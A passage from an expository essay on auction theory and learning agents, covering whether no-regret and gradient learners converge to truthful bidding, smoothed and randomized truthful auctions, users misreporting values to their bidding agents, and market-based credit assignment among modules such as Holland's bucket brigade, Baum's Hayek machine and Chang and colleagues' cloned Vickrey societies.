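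To repair this, let t(b) be the payment. The payoff is vx(b) − t(b), with slope vx′(b) − t′(b). For the slope to change sign exactly at the truth, as it did in the original auction, it should equal (v − b)x′(b). This requires

t′(b) = bx′(b),

so each additional bit of probability has to cost the current bid. If a bid of zero costs nothing, integrating by parts gives

t(b) = bx(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z)dz.

Economists call this the Myerson payment, after Roger Myerson. As the temperature approaches zero, this payment converges to the second price. For the module with value 0.6, the two payment rules compare as follows.

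| Bid | Chance of winning | Payoff when charged 0.5x(b) | Payoff with the Myerson payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.119 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.114 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.103 |

Under the first rule, a bid of 1.0 earns about a third more than the truthful bid. Under the second, the truthful bid does strictly better than every other bid because x(b) rises everywhere, so this smoothed auction has the strict incentive compatibility that the ordinary one lacks. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) uses a little randomization for the same purpose. Smoothing also makes the auction less efficient. When the module bids 0.6 against 0.5, the lower bidder gets the item 27% of the time.

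The faulty payment does less damage when rival bids vary. If they are spread evenly around the module's bid, the upward and downward errors cancel, and the slope is again about v − b. It also does less damage at low temperatures. Kohring and colleagues smooth their auctions in much the same way, and with two bidders their rule matches the faulty one for any bid above the rival's. But they use a temperature of 0.01, at which the module with value 0.6 would gain less than 0.00001 by bidding 1.0. They also prove that if bidders used their equilibrium strategies from the smoothed auction in the original one, each could gain at most an amount proportional to the temperature by bidding differently. In the single-item second-price auction, their smoothed training left a typical gap of only 0.004 between bid and value.

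The proof limits only how much payoff a bidder loses. Where the payoff is flat, a bidder can misreport its value by a lot and lose little. Lowering the temperature also brings back the original problem, because the slope disappears except very close to the rival's bid. Curry, Lyi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions With Differentiable Matching*, face the same trade-off when they train an auction to assign items. They use enough smoothing to keep the gradients from vanishing, but little enough that each item still goes almost entirely to one bidder.

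### Selection without motives

In 1950 Armen Alchian proposed that economists could treat firms as if they maximized profit, even if none of them tried to, because firms that happen to be profitable survive and others disappear. If he was right, auction theory could describe a module that has no preferences, since training would favor behavior with higher payoffs as competition favors profitable firms.

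Some markets seem to be efficient even without selection. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. The only restriction was that buyers could not bid above their values and sellers could not ask less than their costs. This was enough to bring efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders realized, "close to 100 percent". Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came mostly from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

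The result is little evidence about truthful reporting, because the programs bid at random and each bid revealed only that the buyer's value was at least that high. The result also depends on the market. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) writes that only some market outcomes are robust to the intelligence of the traders. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, which replicates the original experiment, finds that the result depends on a subtle assumption about the trading rules.

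A sealed-bid second-price auction performs less well with random bids. Suppose two modules value an item at 10 and 6, and each makes one random bid between zero and its value. The module with the higher value wins only 70% of the time, and the auction realizes an average value of 8.8 out of a possible 10. It would realize more if bids followed the values more closely, so it matters whether selection can produce such bids.

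Selection reliably removes behavior that always earns less than some alternative. But in the second-price auction, a misreport is only weakly dominated, meaning the truth never earns less and sometimes earns more. Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang showed in 1992 that selection need not eliminate weakly dominated strategies. To see why, suppose there are many copies of each of the two modules, and they meet in pairs. Each high-value copy bids either its true value of 10 or 4, and each low-value copy bids either its true value of 6 or 3.

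| High-value bid | Low-value bid | High-value payoff | Low-value payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

A low-value copy gains from being truthful only when it meets a high-value copy that bids 4. Let h and l be the truthful shares of the high-value and low-value copies. In a standard model of selection, the replicator equation, a type of behavior spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average for its group. This gives

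dh/dt = 4l·h(1 − h) and dl/dt = 2(1 − h)·l(1 − l).

Both truthful shares rise at first. But the advantage of truthfulness among the low-value copies shrinks to nothing as the high-value copies that bid 4 die out. The quantity (1 − l)√h stays constant, so if both shares start at one half, selection ends with every high-value copy truthful and about 35% of the low-value copies still bidding 3. The right module wins every auction, but it pays about 4.9 on average instead of 6. The final shares also depend on the starting shares, which they wouldn't if truthfulness were strictly better.

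Continued randomness restores some of the pressure towards truthfulness. If 1% of the high-value copies always bid 4, a low-value copy gains an extra 0.02 on average by being truthful. But other random changes can outweigh an advantage this small. John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson studied this problem in 1995 using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the offer or leaves both with nothing. Responders always lose money by refusing a small offer, but once proposers have learned to be generous, small offers are rare, so responders have little pressure to stop refusing them. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson showed that a noisy learning process can readily settle into this pattern. A module's readiness to misreport could persist in the same way if training seldom produces the situations in which it does worse by misreporting.

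### Mechanisms in which ties do no harm

The survivors in the example changed only the price, but ties can also give an item to the module with the lower value. Suppose that the module with value 10 bids 2 and the one with value 6 bids 12. The second module wins, pays 2, and can't do better with another bid. The first could win only by bidding above 12, and it would then pay 12 for something worth 10. This is a Nash equilibrium, and a small change to either module's bid doesn't affect that module's own payoff, so gradient training would leave both bids unchanged.

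Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, propose a stricter standard to exclude such cases, partly in response to laboratory experiments in which few people revealed their true values in second-price auctions and under the Clarke charge. A mechanism is secure if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium produces the outcome that truthful reports would produce. Participants may still misreport in equilibrium, but only in ways that leave the outcome unchanged.

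They characterize such mechanisms by adding one condition to DSIC, the rectangular property. It applies to any set of reports where each participant would do equally well by switching to the truth while the others' reports stay the same. The property requires that the outcome also stay the same if all of them switch together. The two conditions are sufficient because no participant in a Nash equilibrium can gain by switching to the truth, and under DSIC none can lose by it. Each participant therefore does equally well either way, so the rectangular property guarantees that the equilibrium outcome is the truthful one.

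The argument relies only on comparing each participant's payoff with what it would have earned by always being truthful, so it can extend beyond fixed reports. Saijo and colleagues prove that it covers correlated equilibria, in which participants' choices are random and may depend on one another. It is therefore relevant to learning algorithms, which often keep varying their reports.

Some Groves mechanisms meet the standard. Suppose that n modules must agree on one number, such as a shared threshold, and that each loses the squared distance between the chosen number and its own ideal, θ. The best choice is the average of the ideals, so the mechanism averages the reports. With a Groves payment, the payoff of a module that reports r works out as

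a term it cannot affect − (r − θ)²/n.

The loss from misreporting is again the Brier score's squared error, divided by the number of modules. With three modules, one that has an ideal of 0.6 and reports 0.9 loses 0.03, whatever the other two report. The slope points towards the truthful report from every starting position and is zero only there, so training a module on this payoff would not depend on the other modules' reports happening to penalise misreports.

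The auction can't have this property. Saijo and colleagues prove that when the decision is a choice between separate options and values can be any number, no secure mechanism always picks the option with the highest total value. They do find other secure rules. One keeps the status quo unless every participant approves a change, so a single participant can block a change that would greatly benefit everyone else.

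A designer who wants both security and the highest total value therefore needs a decision that can vary by degrees. For example, a system might divide computing time among its modules instead of handing control to one. Saijo and colleagues show that a Groves mechanism can divide a resource securely if each additional unit is worth less than the last and giving everything to one participant is never best. In their example, the h in the Groves payment has to be a constant, which rules out the Clarke charge. A module that receives nothing may still be able to misreport without penalty. This doesn't affect anyone else when h is constant, but it could change the other modules' payments if each module's charge depended on the others' reports.

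## Do learning bidders become truthful in repeated truthful auctions?

Many advertisers use software that adjusts its bids for online ad slots according to past results. Economists and computer scientists have therefore studied what happens when learning algorithms repeatedly bid against each other under the same rules. The algorithms in their theorems have an update rule and a payoff but no preferences, so the results bear directly on whether such bidders learn to bid truthfully in a truthful auction.

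Most of the theorems concern no-regret learners. An algorithm's regret after T auctions is the total payoff that the best single bid would have earned, chosen in hindsight, minus the total that the algorithm did earn. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per auction shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever its rivals do. A standard example is multiplicative weights. The algorithm gives every possible bid a weight of 1 at the start, and picks each bid with a probability proportional to its weight. After each auction it works out what every bid would have earned and updates

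new weight = old weight × e^(η × payoff of that bid),

where η is the learning rate, often about 1/√T. When η is small, the probabilities follow the replicator equation, with the probability of a bid in place of its share of a population.

### Why the losing bidder stops learning

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) had two multiplicative-weights learners, with fixed values of 1 and 0.5, compete in repeated second-price auctions where neither could bid above its value. If both had become truthful, the higher-value learner would have won every auction and paid 0.5. It won all but a few early auctions but paid only about 0.27 on average, because the other learner kept bidding anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

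Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens for any two different values. Here is the argument for values of 1 and 0.5, with bids in steps of 0.01.

1. For the low bidder, a bid of 0.5 never earns less than a lower bid, so its probability never falls below its starting level of 1 in 51.
2. Whenever the low bidder bids 0.5, the high bidder earns nothing from a lower bid and 0.5 from any higher one. Its low bids keep losing weight relative to its high bids, and their probability shrinks geometrically.
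3. The high bidder therefore bids low enough to lose in only a limited number of auctions, roughly a constant divided by η, however long the series goes on.
4. The low bidder's weights change only in those auctions. In all the others, every bid it could make earns 0, and multiplying a weight by e^0 leaves it as it was.

Each of these few auctions changes the logarithm of a weight by at most η times 0.5, so the total change is limited and the low bidder ends with some probability on every bid. Its early wins made higher bids slightly more likely, so the price averaged 0.27 instead of the 0.25 that an even spread would give.

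The low bidder is still a no-regret learner, since no fixed bid would have earned it anything once its rival's bids had settled. Low regret, like DSIC, doesn't determine which report a bidder makes when several give the same payoff.

Aggarwal and colleagues extend the result to every deterministic truthful auction of one item between two such learners, as long as the winner makes a profit when both bid truthfully. In these auctions, a bidder wins if its bid reaches a threshold that depends only on the other bid, and pays that threshold. Once the winner has settled, the runner-up again receives only zero payoffs.

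They also show that the outcome depends on how fast the two bidders learn. The winner stops making losing bids after about 1/η auctions, where η is the winner's learning rate, and until then the runner-up's weights move at the runner-up's rate. The runner-up never becomes truthful if the ratio of its learning rate to the winner's stays bounded as T grows, but it does become truthful in the second-price auction and many similar ones if that ratio grows without limit.

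In the earlier example of modules with values of 10 and 6, the low-value module ended up placing 35% of its bids at 3 instead of the truthful 6. If its learning rate is k times its rival's, the same calculation gives a final share of (1/2)^(1 + k/2), which is 12.5% for k = 4 and 1.6% for k = 10. To reduce underbidding this way, a designer would need to know beforehand which module would lose. If the designer fixes the rates first and both values then come from the same distribution, the losing module learns no faster than its rival at least half the time.

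### What users should tell their own agents

In Kolumbus and Nisan's setting, each algorithm bids for a user who tells it what the item is worth to them. The winner pays a low price, which gives users a reason to lie. Suppose one user values the item at 0.4 and the rival agent's user values it at 0.5. If the first user reports 0.4, their agent almost always loses. If they claim a value of 1, their agent soon wins every auction at an average price of about 0.27. They gain about 0.13 each time, and the item goes to the person who values it less.

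Kolumbus and Nisan call the users' choice of instructions a meta-game. Each user's strategy is the value they declare, and their payoff is their average long-run earnings at their true value. When one user declares a very high value, the price settles near half of the other's declaration, so the high declarer profits as long as the other declares less than about twice the high declarer's true value. In equilibrium, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other declares anything below about twice the first user's true value. Truthful instructions can be a best reply for the user who loses, but they are not a dominant strategy for either user.

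Under first-price rules, users do best by telling their bidding agents their true values. If the agent with value 1 settled on bids near 0.3, the agent with value 0.5 could profit by bidding slightly more, so it would keep getting feedback that favors higher bids until the price approached 0.5. The agent with value 1 ends up bidding about 0.5, because the winner pays its own bid and would pay more than necessary by staying far above that level. This agent misreports its value to the auction, but its user has no reason to misreport to the agent, because the winner pays about the second-highest declared value, as in a truthful second-price auction.

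Kolumbus and Nisan's proof covers mean-based learners, a class that includes multiplicative weights. These algorithms almost never choose a bid whose total past payoff is clearly worse than another's. If the gap exceeds γT, where T is the number of rounds, the algorithm picks the worse bid with probability at most γ, and γ shrinks to zero as T grows. The proof also assumes that the long-run pattern of bids converges. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the result to auctions with a minimum price and to bidders who weigh payments differently.

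The incentive to mislead one's own agent also exists outside auctions. A no-regret algorithm adjusts to its rivals' play but does not account for how its own play changes what they learn. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example in which two firms choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs either firm 0.5. If both firms give their agents the true cost, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm claims a cost of 3/8 while the other reports truthfully, the first earns 1/32, because its agent produces more and the rival's agent learns to produce less. But if both firms misreport, they end up claiming costs of 2/5 and earning only 1/50 each.

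They prove that even a user with a dominant strategy in the underlying game may gain by misinforming their agent. This happens if the user would do better by publicly committing to another strategy and letting the rival respond, provided that the agent accepts a wide enough range of instructions. The theorem gives reason to doubt that a DSIC rule, which makes honesty dominant in each round, also makes it dominant for anyone who acts through a learner.

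*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives a general formula for a user's gain from lying to an agent: the payoff from the best action that any instruction could produce, minus the payoff from the action that truthful instructions produce. If the agent simply bids whatever value it receives, the user does best by telling the truth in a second-price auction and lying in a first-price one, the reverse of Kolumbus and Nisan's result for learning agents. The formula holds the other agents fixed, so it applies to Kolumbus and Nisan's setting only if that means fixing the rival's algorithm and not its bids. If the user's value is 0.4 and a rival with a value of 0.5 has learned to win, the rival's bids are above 0.4, and outbidding them would bring the user no profit. The user gains from exaggerating in the meta-game only because it changes what the rival learns.

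By the same formula, a safety limit on an agent can reward users for lying. Suppose the best bid is half the user's value, but a rule caps the agent's bids at 40% of the value the user reports. The user can then get the best bid by overstating the value by 25%. Dube imposed this kind of cap on language models from five providers and found that, with every model, users could gain by inflating their reports.

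### Values that change between auctions

When bidders' values are fixed, the winner's bid can settle permanently above the loser's. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies bidders who each draw a new value before every auction. It proves that mean-based learners then become truthful with high probability, both in the second-price auction and in a VCG auction of several ad slots. The result applies to their bids late in the series, not just to an average over time.

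The theorem also requires that the highest value among a bidder's rivals take each value on the grid with at least some minimum probability τ, and that the learners all bid at random in an initial phase.

During that phase, a misreport sometimes loses a profitable auction or wins an unprofitable one, so the truthful bid gains a lead in total payoff. Once the lead is large enough, mean-based learners mostly bid truthfully. Their bids still vary because their values do, so misreports keep earning less than truthful bids, much as they did when bids were random, and the lead keeps growing. Feng and colleagues complete the proof by induction over longer and longer blocks of auctions.

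The theoretical guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. With n bidders, H possible bids and T₀ random rounds, one term in the bound on the probability of an untruthful bid is

4e^(−τ²T₀/(32n²H²)).

For two bidders with ten equally likely values, this term falls to 1% only after about 7.7 million random rounds. In simulations, Feng and colleagues saw much faster convergence. They also trained deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the payoff of each possible bid. With 100 possible values and bids, these networks also approached truthful bidding in second-price auctions, although the theorem does not cover them.

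Redrawn values and the random phase could each explain the contrast with the frozen loser. Kolumbus and Nisan emphasize the random phase, and Aggarwal and colleagues emphasize the redrawn values. The weight updates suggest that either can help. Take a learner with a fixed value of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.001, whose rival bids at random between 0 and 1. After 100,000 auctions, the weight on 0.5 is typically about 23 times the weight on 0.25, but only 1.6 times the weight on 0.4, because bids near the true value earn almost the same payoff. A longer random phase would make the learner nearly truthful before its rival began to win every time. But the learner would then stay truthful only because its weights had stopped changing, and nothing would correct them if they were later disturbed, whereas redrawn values keep supplying a signal that corrects them.

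### Adding randomness to the rules

If the bidders' circumstances do not vary enough, the auction can provide the variation itself. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based learners become truthful in every strictly incentive-compatible auction, whatever their learning rates. When the set of possible bids is finite, every misreport earns less than the truth by at least some fixed amount per auction. The misreport's total payoff therefore falls further behind with each auction, and a mean-based learner eventually stops choosing it.

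Their main example, the staircase auction, picks one of two bidders with equal probability and then gives it the item with a probability equal to its bid, which lies between 0 and 1. A bidder that bids b therefore wins with probability b/2, and the Myerson payment comes to b²/4. With value v, its expected payoff is

vb/2 − b²/4 = v²/4 − (v − b)²/4.

The loss from misreporting is a quarter of the squared error, so the auction works like a Brier score for values. This loss doesn't depend on the rival's bid, so a bidder still gets a learning signal when the rival always wins.

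Used alone, this auction leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time when the truthful bids are 1 and 0.5, and it raises 0.31 on average, compared with 0.50 in the second-price auction. But a designer can run it in a small random fraction of rounds and use the second-price auction in the rest. The mixture is still strictly incentive compatible, because truthful bidding is at least as good as any misreport in the second-price auction and strictly better in the other. As T grows, the fraction can shrink towards zero slowly enough that the learners still become truthful. The most a user could gain by misinforming their agent then also shrinks to zero.

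A larger fraction q makes the learners truthful sooner but loses more revenue once they are. Aggarwal and colleagues measure revenue loss relative to a second-price auction with truthful bids. With standard learning rates, the learners take roughly √T/q rounds to become truthful, and the auction loses revenue in each of those rounds. After that, the randomness costs roughly q per round, or qT in total. The sum √T/q + qT is smallest when q is about T^(−1/4), which makes the total loss of order T^(3/4). They prove that no truthful auction can improve on this order if its rules stay the same in every round.

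The seller can reduce the loss to about √T, apart from logarithmic factors, by using a strictly incentive-compatible auction until the learners are truthful and then switching to the ordinary second-price auction. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lowers the loss from about 32,000 to 1,000. The seller must fix the time of the switch in advance, because a switch that depended on the bids could give bidders a new reason to misreport. The constants also matter, since the bound for the staircase version grows with the square of the number of possible bids.

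### How changing rules can exploit a learner

A schedule of truthful auctions can help learners become truthful, but a seller who is allowed to use other rules can exploit them. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a mean-based buyer whose value changes at random from round to round. Half the time the value is 1/4, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. The best fixed price earns the seller 300 over 1,200 rounds.

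The seller can do better by allowing only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing. A bid of 1 gets the item free for the first 600 rounds and at a price of 1 for the last 600. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value:

| Buyer's value | Bids 1 until round | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 800 | Losses of 3/4 per round use up the early gains |
| 1/2 | 1,200 | Losses of 1/2 per round use up the early gains only at the end |
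| 1 | 1,200 | A price of 1 never causes a loss |

The buyer pays 1 in all of rounds 601 to 800 and in about half of the remaining 400 rounds, so the seller earns about 400. A seller who offers more bids and times the free and expensive periods carefully can take almost the whole value of the items, which is 600 here. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers with values drawn from the same distribution.

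The result requires a seller who can vary the rules over time and a buyer willing to bid above its value. If the buyer never bids above its value, a first-price auction with a falling minimum price can still earn more than the best fixed price. The seller earns 350 this way in a version of the example, but generally can't capture the buyer's full value with this method.

The choice of algorithm also matters. In the example, the buyer would have done better at value 1/2 by stopping at round 800, as it did at value 1/4. Braverman and colleagues construct a no-regret algorithm that makes such comparisons between values, and prove that no seller can earn significantly more from it than by posting the best fixed price. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any no-regret algorithm gains similar protection if it learns a whole rule for turning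 values into bids, with bids that never fall as values rise. The algorithm represents this rule by the share of values assigned to each bid, and learns from the gradient of the payoff with respect to those shares.

Modules in a larger system could face the same problem even without a hostile seller. If engineers change the rewards during training, a module may continue a behavior that the old rules rewarded long after the new rules begin to penalize it. Proving that the final rules are truthful does not rule this out.

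### Gradient learners

Neural networks usually train by gradient methods, and many of these are not mean-based. Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, study online gradient ascent, which raises or lowers the probability of each bid according to its payoff and then adjusts the results so they remain valid probabilities. They show that when bidders in a first-price auction have fixed values and the two with the highest values use this method, average revenue ends up no more than two bid steps below the second-highest value. Unlike Kolumbus and Nisan, they do not assume that the bids converge.

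Two further papers study first-price auctions in which bidders have private, varying values. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) finds that the usual no-regret guarantees do not explain why gradient learners end near equilibrium, and proposes a narrower equilibrium concept that describes their behavior better. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026) proves convergence for a class of games that includes these auctions, even though they violate the Minty condition. The proof requires all bidders to share one evolving strategy.

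These results concern reaching an equilibrium in which bidders shade their bids, so they don't establish truthfulness. In a second-price auction with fixed values, gradient ascent, like multiplicative weights, can leave the loser bidding below its value. In the example with values of 10 and 6, gradient ascent with very small steps stops with 39% of the low-value learner's bids still at 3.

Strict incentive compatibility also helps with gradient ascent, although the mean-based proof no longer applies. Ahunbay and colleagues note that gradient ascent can keep playing an action even if another action always earns more. In a strictly incentive-compatible auction, it can't keep misreporting, at least when the learner adjusts a separate probability for each bid and sees what every bid would have earned. Truthful bidding earns the most in every round, so each step then moves probability towards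 it.

System designers can also avoid the problem by not training the bids. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes auctions among language-model agents in which the language models stay frozen and a small network bids for each one. In second-price auctions, the system sets each bid equal to the network's estimate of the agent's value. It uses learned bidding strategies only in first-price auctions, so the paper does not test whether the agents would learn to bid truthfully in second-price ones.

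### Conditions for convergence

The theorems support several routes to truthful bidding:

- **Continuing variation.** Rivals' bids keep landing between the learner's possible misreports and its value. Redrawn values can ensure this, but Feng and colleagues' proof also needs the initial random phase.
- **Strict incentive compatibility.** This is the only route that doesn't depend on what the other bidders do, and it costs some efficiency.
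- **Learning before the signal disappears.** With fixed values in a second-price auction, the eventual loser needs either a long random phase or a much higher learning rate than the winner.

All three also depend on the rules staying the same, or changing only from one truthful auction to another on a schedule that the bids can't influence. The learner must be able to adjust its bid for each value separately, as the algorithms in the theorems do by keeping a separate record for each value. Neural networks share parameters across values, so the evidence that these conditions are enough for them comes mainly from experiments in small auctions.

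## What happens when the modules of one system bid against each other?

In the auctions described so far, bids decide who gets the item but don't affect what it is worth. When the bidders are modules of one system that work in sequence, bids also affect the item's value. A module that does an early part of a task may get no reward from the outside world, so its reward has to come from the modules that use its work. The value of its turn then depends on what they bid. Researchers have built learning systems on this principle since the 1980s, but only started using truthful auctions in them much later.

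### The bucket brigade

*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) describes John Holland's classifier systems, which consist of simple rules, called classifiers, that communicate through a shared list of messages. Each classifier has a condition, a message to post, and a number called its strength. In every cycle, the classifiers whose conditions match a message on the list bid based on their strength. The highest bidders post their messages and pay their bids to the classifiers that posted the matching messages in the previous cycle. Some messages act on the world, for example by moving a robot, and a useful result earns a reward for the classifiers active at the time. Holland called this payment scheme the bucket brigade.

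Suppose rule A must fire before rule B, B's action earns 10, and each rule bids a tenth of its strength. B grows stronger as long as it bids less than 10, so its strength settles at 100. B then passes its bid of 10 to A every time, so A's strength also settles at 100. A's bid now reflects the value of enabling B, although A never receives a reward directly.

The winner pays its own bid, which would lead a profit-seeking bidder to bid below its value. A classifier can't do this, because its bid is a fixed share of its strength. Its strength changes until its income and payments balance, and this adjustment, rather than the auction rule, makes the bids accurate.

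Some rules could exploit this payment system, however. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learning systems turn feedback into improvements, describes "parasites" that gained wealth by activating useful rules without contributing anything. In the example, suppose that whenever A fires, a rule P also posts a message that matches B's condition. If B splits its payment equally, P collects 5 each time without contributing. A's strength falls to 50, and a useless rule may start to outbid it. Some researchers stopped paying individual rules and evolved whole sets of rules, which survived or failed together. Backpropagation later offered a way to pass credit back along a chain without payments.

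Another weakness, Kwee and colleagues point out, is that Holland's system could create money out of nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's systems of 1987 were the first to conserve it, apart from consumption and external rewards. In his neural bucket brigade of 1989, the money was the weight of the connections in a neural network, so a connection that earned more also had more influence. Conserving money didn't guarantee that modules earned it by doing something useful. In one of the 1987 systems, modules could steal money from others and spend it on actions that didn't help the system.

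### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum's Hayek machine treats the right to act as property. At each step, the module that owns this right sells it to the highest bidder. The buyer pays its bid, acts, collects any reward, and then receives the next buyer's payment. Baum (1996) writes in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that these prices come to estimate the future reward from using each module, select the module with the highest estimate to act next, and keep out new modules unless they have a higher expected utility than their direct competitors. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), Baum reports that the machine solved harder planning problems in a simulated world of blocks than any previous learning algorithm.

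The buyer still pays its own bid, but the entry of new modules can keep bids close to the true value of a turn. If a turn is worth 10 and the current winner bids 7, a newcomer with the same skill can bid 7.1, take the turn and still make a profit.

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a late version of the machine and tested it in a small maze. Two positions in the maze looked identical but required opposite moves, so the system had to store one bit in memory before reaching them. After about 1,000 attempts, it had learned to reach the food, and all the bids had converged to the reward of 100. These bids were accurate because each module's action led to that reward. But the researchers had also added a standard reinforcement-learning update to the bids to speed up convergence, so competition alone may not explain the result.

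Competition could also disrupt modules that worked. In a task of copying a stack of colored blocks, a system of five hand-written modules was building stacks of 20 within 800 attempts. When these modules could create new ones, progress became much slower, probably because the new modules always won the auctions by bidding slightly more. Without the hand-written modules to start from, the system typically got stuck at stacks of five blocks.

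### Neurons paid by a scoring rule

A system can also reward its parts with a scoring rule instead of a price. *Cortical prediction markets* (Balduzzi, 2014) does this with model neurons, each of which fires when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. A neuron that fires receives a utility signal, which might represent a chemical such as dopamine, multiplied by how far the sum exceeds the threshold. It also receives a penalty for large weights. The paper treats each connection to the neuron as a trader that invests in its own weight.

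Take one connection with weight w. Let m be the average of the utility signal, counted as zero at any moment when the input and the neuron do not both fire. If the cost is w²/2, the connection's average score, apart from a term that its weight doesn't affect, is

mw − w²/2 = m²/2 − (w − m)²/2.

The best weight is therefore m. Any other weight gives a loss of half the square of its distance from m, similar to a forecaster's loss under the Brier score. If the input and the neuron fire together half the time, and the signal averages 0.6 when they do, the best weight is 0.3.

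This calculation treats the neuron's firing as fixed, but a larger weight makes the neuron fire on new inputs, which might bring large losses. Balduzzi rules this out with an assumption called "no nasty surprises", under which a small enough step along the gradient always raises the score.

In a footnote, Balduzzi says that "truthful reporting" is the wrong phrase for neurons and replaces it with "faithful encoding". The type in this theorem is the number m, which an observer could calculate by recording the signals, and the neuron need not have any beliefs about it.

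Accurate weights also let neurons learn to help one another. A connection's weight measures how useful one neuron's output is to the next, so Balduzzi estimates a neuron's usefulness by roughly adding up its outgoing weights and includes this estimate in the neuron's reward. The estimate is accurate only if the weights are, so cooperation between neurons depends on faithful encoding within each one. Networks trained this way learned simple tasks.

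### An auction at every step

Before 2020, as far as Chang and colleagues could find, nobody had proved that the bidding schemes in these internal economies would make the whole system perform its task well. They attempted a proof by changing the price to Vickrey's. Each of their modules has a bidding policy and a fixed transformation that turns one state of the task into another, for example by moving a robot left. At every step, all the modules bid for the right to transform the current state. The winner's payoff is

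reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid at this step),

where γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1. The losers get nothing.

Suppose first that each module is given its Q-value, the total future reward the system can expect if this module acts now and the best available module acts at every later step. If winning is worth exactly that much to the module, each step is an ordinary second-price auction. Bidding the Q-value is then a dominant strategy, and the highest bidder is by definition the best module to act.

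In practice no one knows the Q-values in advance, and a module's revenue depends on what the next winner bids. Suppose one module can prepare a state from which another can earn 10. Ignoring discounting, the first module's Q-value is 10. But if nobody bids more than 3 for the prepared state, the first module loses money if it pays 6 for its turn. Bidding the Q-value is best only if later modules also bid theirs, so it is a Nash equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy.

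Within each auction, the second-price rule still makes it best for a module to bid the revenue it will receive, which is 3 in the example. That bid would truthfully report the module's assigned payoff but misstate its value to the system, because the payoff depends on another module's mistake.

If the task has a fixed number of steps, Chang and colleagues get a stronger result by working backwards. At the last step, a module's revenue is just its reward, so truthful bidding is dominant. If all modules bid truthfully there, their bids fix the values one step earlier, which makes truthful bidding dominant at that step too, and so on back to the start. Bidding Q-values is the only Nash equilibrium that survives this repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies. But training can leave weakly dominated bids in place, as earlier examples showed, and any that remain at the last step change the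 values at the step before.

Chang and colleagues claim in their introduction that the whole system has a dominant-strategy equilibrium, but their main theorem establishes only a Nash equilibrium.

### Bubbles and duplicates

A Nash equilibrium can also be a bad outcome, as in the earlier auction, where the module with the lower value won by overbidding. In Chang and colleagues' example, two modules have values of 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0, so the first wins and pays nothing, and the system keeps using the worse module.

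In a sequence of auctions, the bid of 100 causes a further problem because the previous winner receives it. Suppose an earlier module can lead the system either to this state or to one with a reward of 50. The module earns more by choosing this state, even though this state is worth at most 2. The buyer pays nothing, so the system has created 100 units of credit. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

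The remedy is to give each module a duplicate that performs the same transformation, which makes the system a "cloned Vickrey society". When duplicates bid their shared Q-value, the highest and second-highest bids are equal. Each winner then receives what the next winner pays, and the bubble disappears.

Duplicates don't eliminate the bad equilibrium, though. If two modules have a value of 1 and two have a value of 2, it is still a Nash equilibrium for one of the modules with a value of 1 to bid 100 and the rest to bid 0, because any other module would have to pay 100 to win. The theorem guarantees that truthful bidding is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

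Duplicates can still help during training. Training needs rival bids that fall between a module's bid and its value, and a duplicate is likely to supply them because it has the same value. In Chang and colleagues' main experiments, the two duplicates also shared one bidding network, so a module that learned to bid far too much would usually face an equally high bid from its duplicate and have to pay it. Chang and colleagues also tried separate networks and found little difference in overall performance.

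### What trained bidders did

In the experiments, each bidding network took the current state as input and produced a probability distribution over bids between 0 and 1, from which the system drew a bid. Chang and colleagues trained the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

Their simplest test had one step and four possible actions, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Modules with duplicates learned to bid closest to these values and chose the best action most reliably. Without duplicates, bids in second-price auctions were more spread out. The researchers left out a random selection of modules in each round. Otherwise the module worth 0.8 could have won every auction, leaving the others with nothing to learn from, like the losing bidders in repeated auctions with fixed values.

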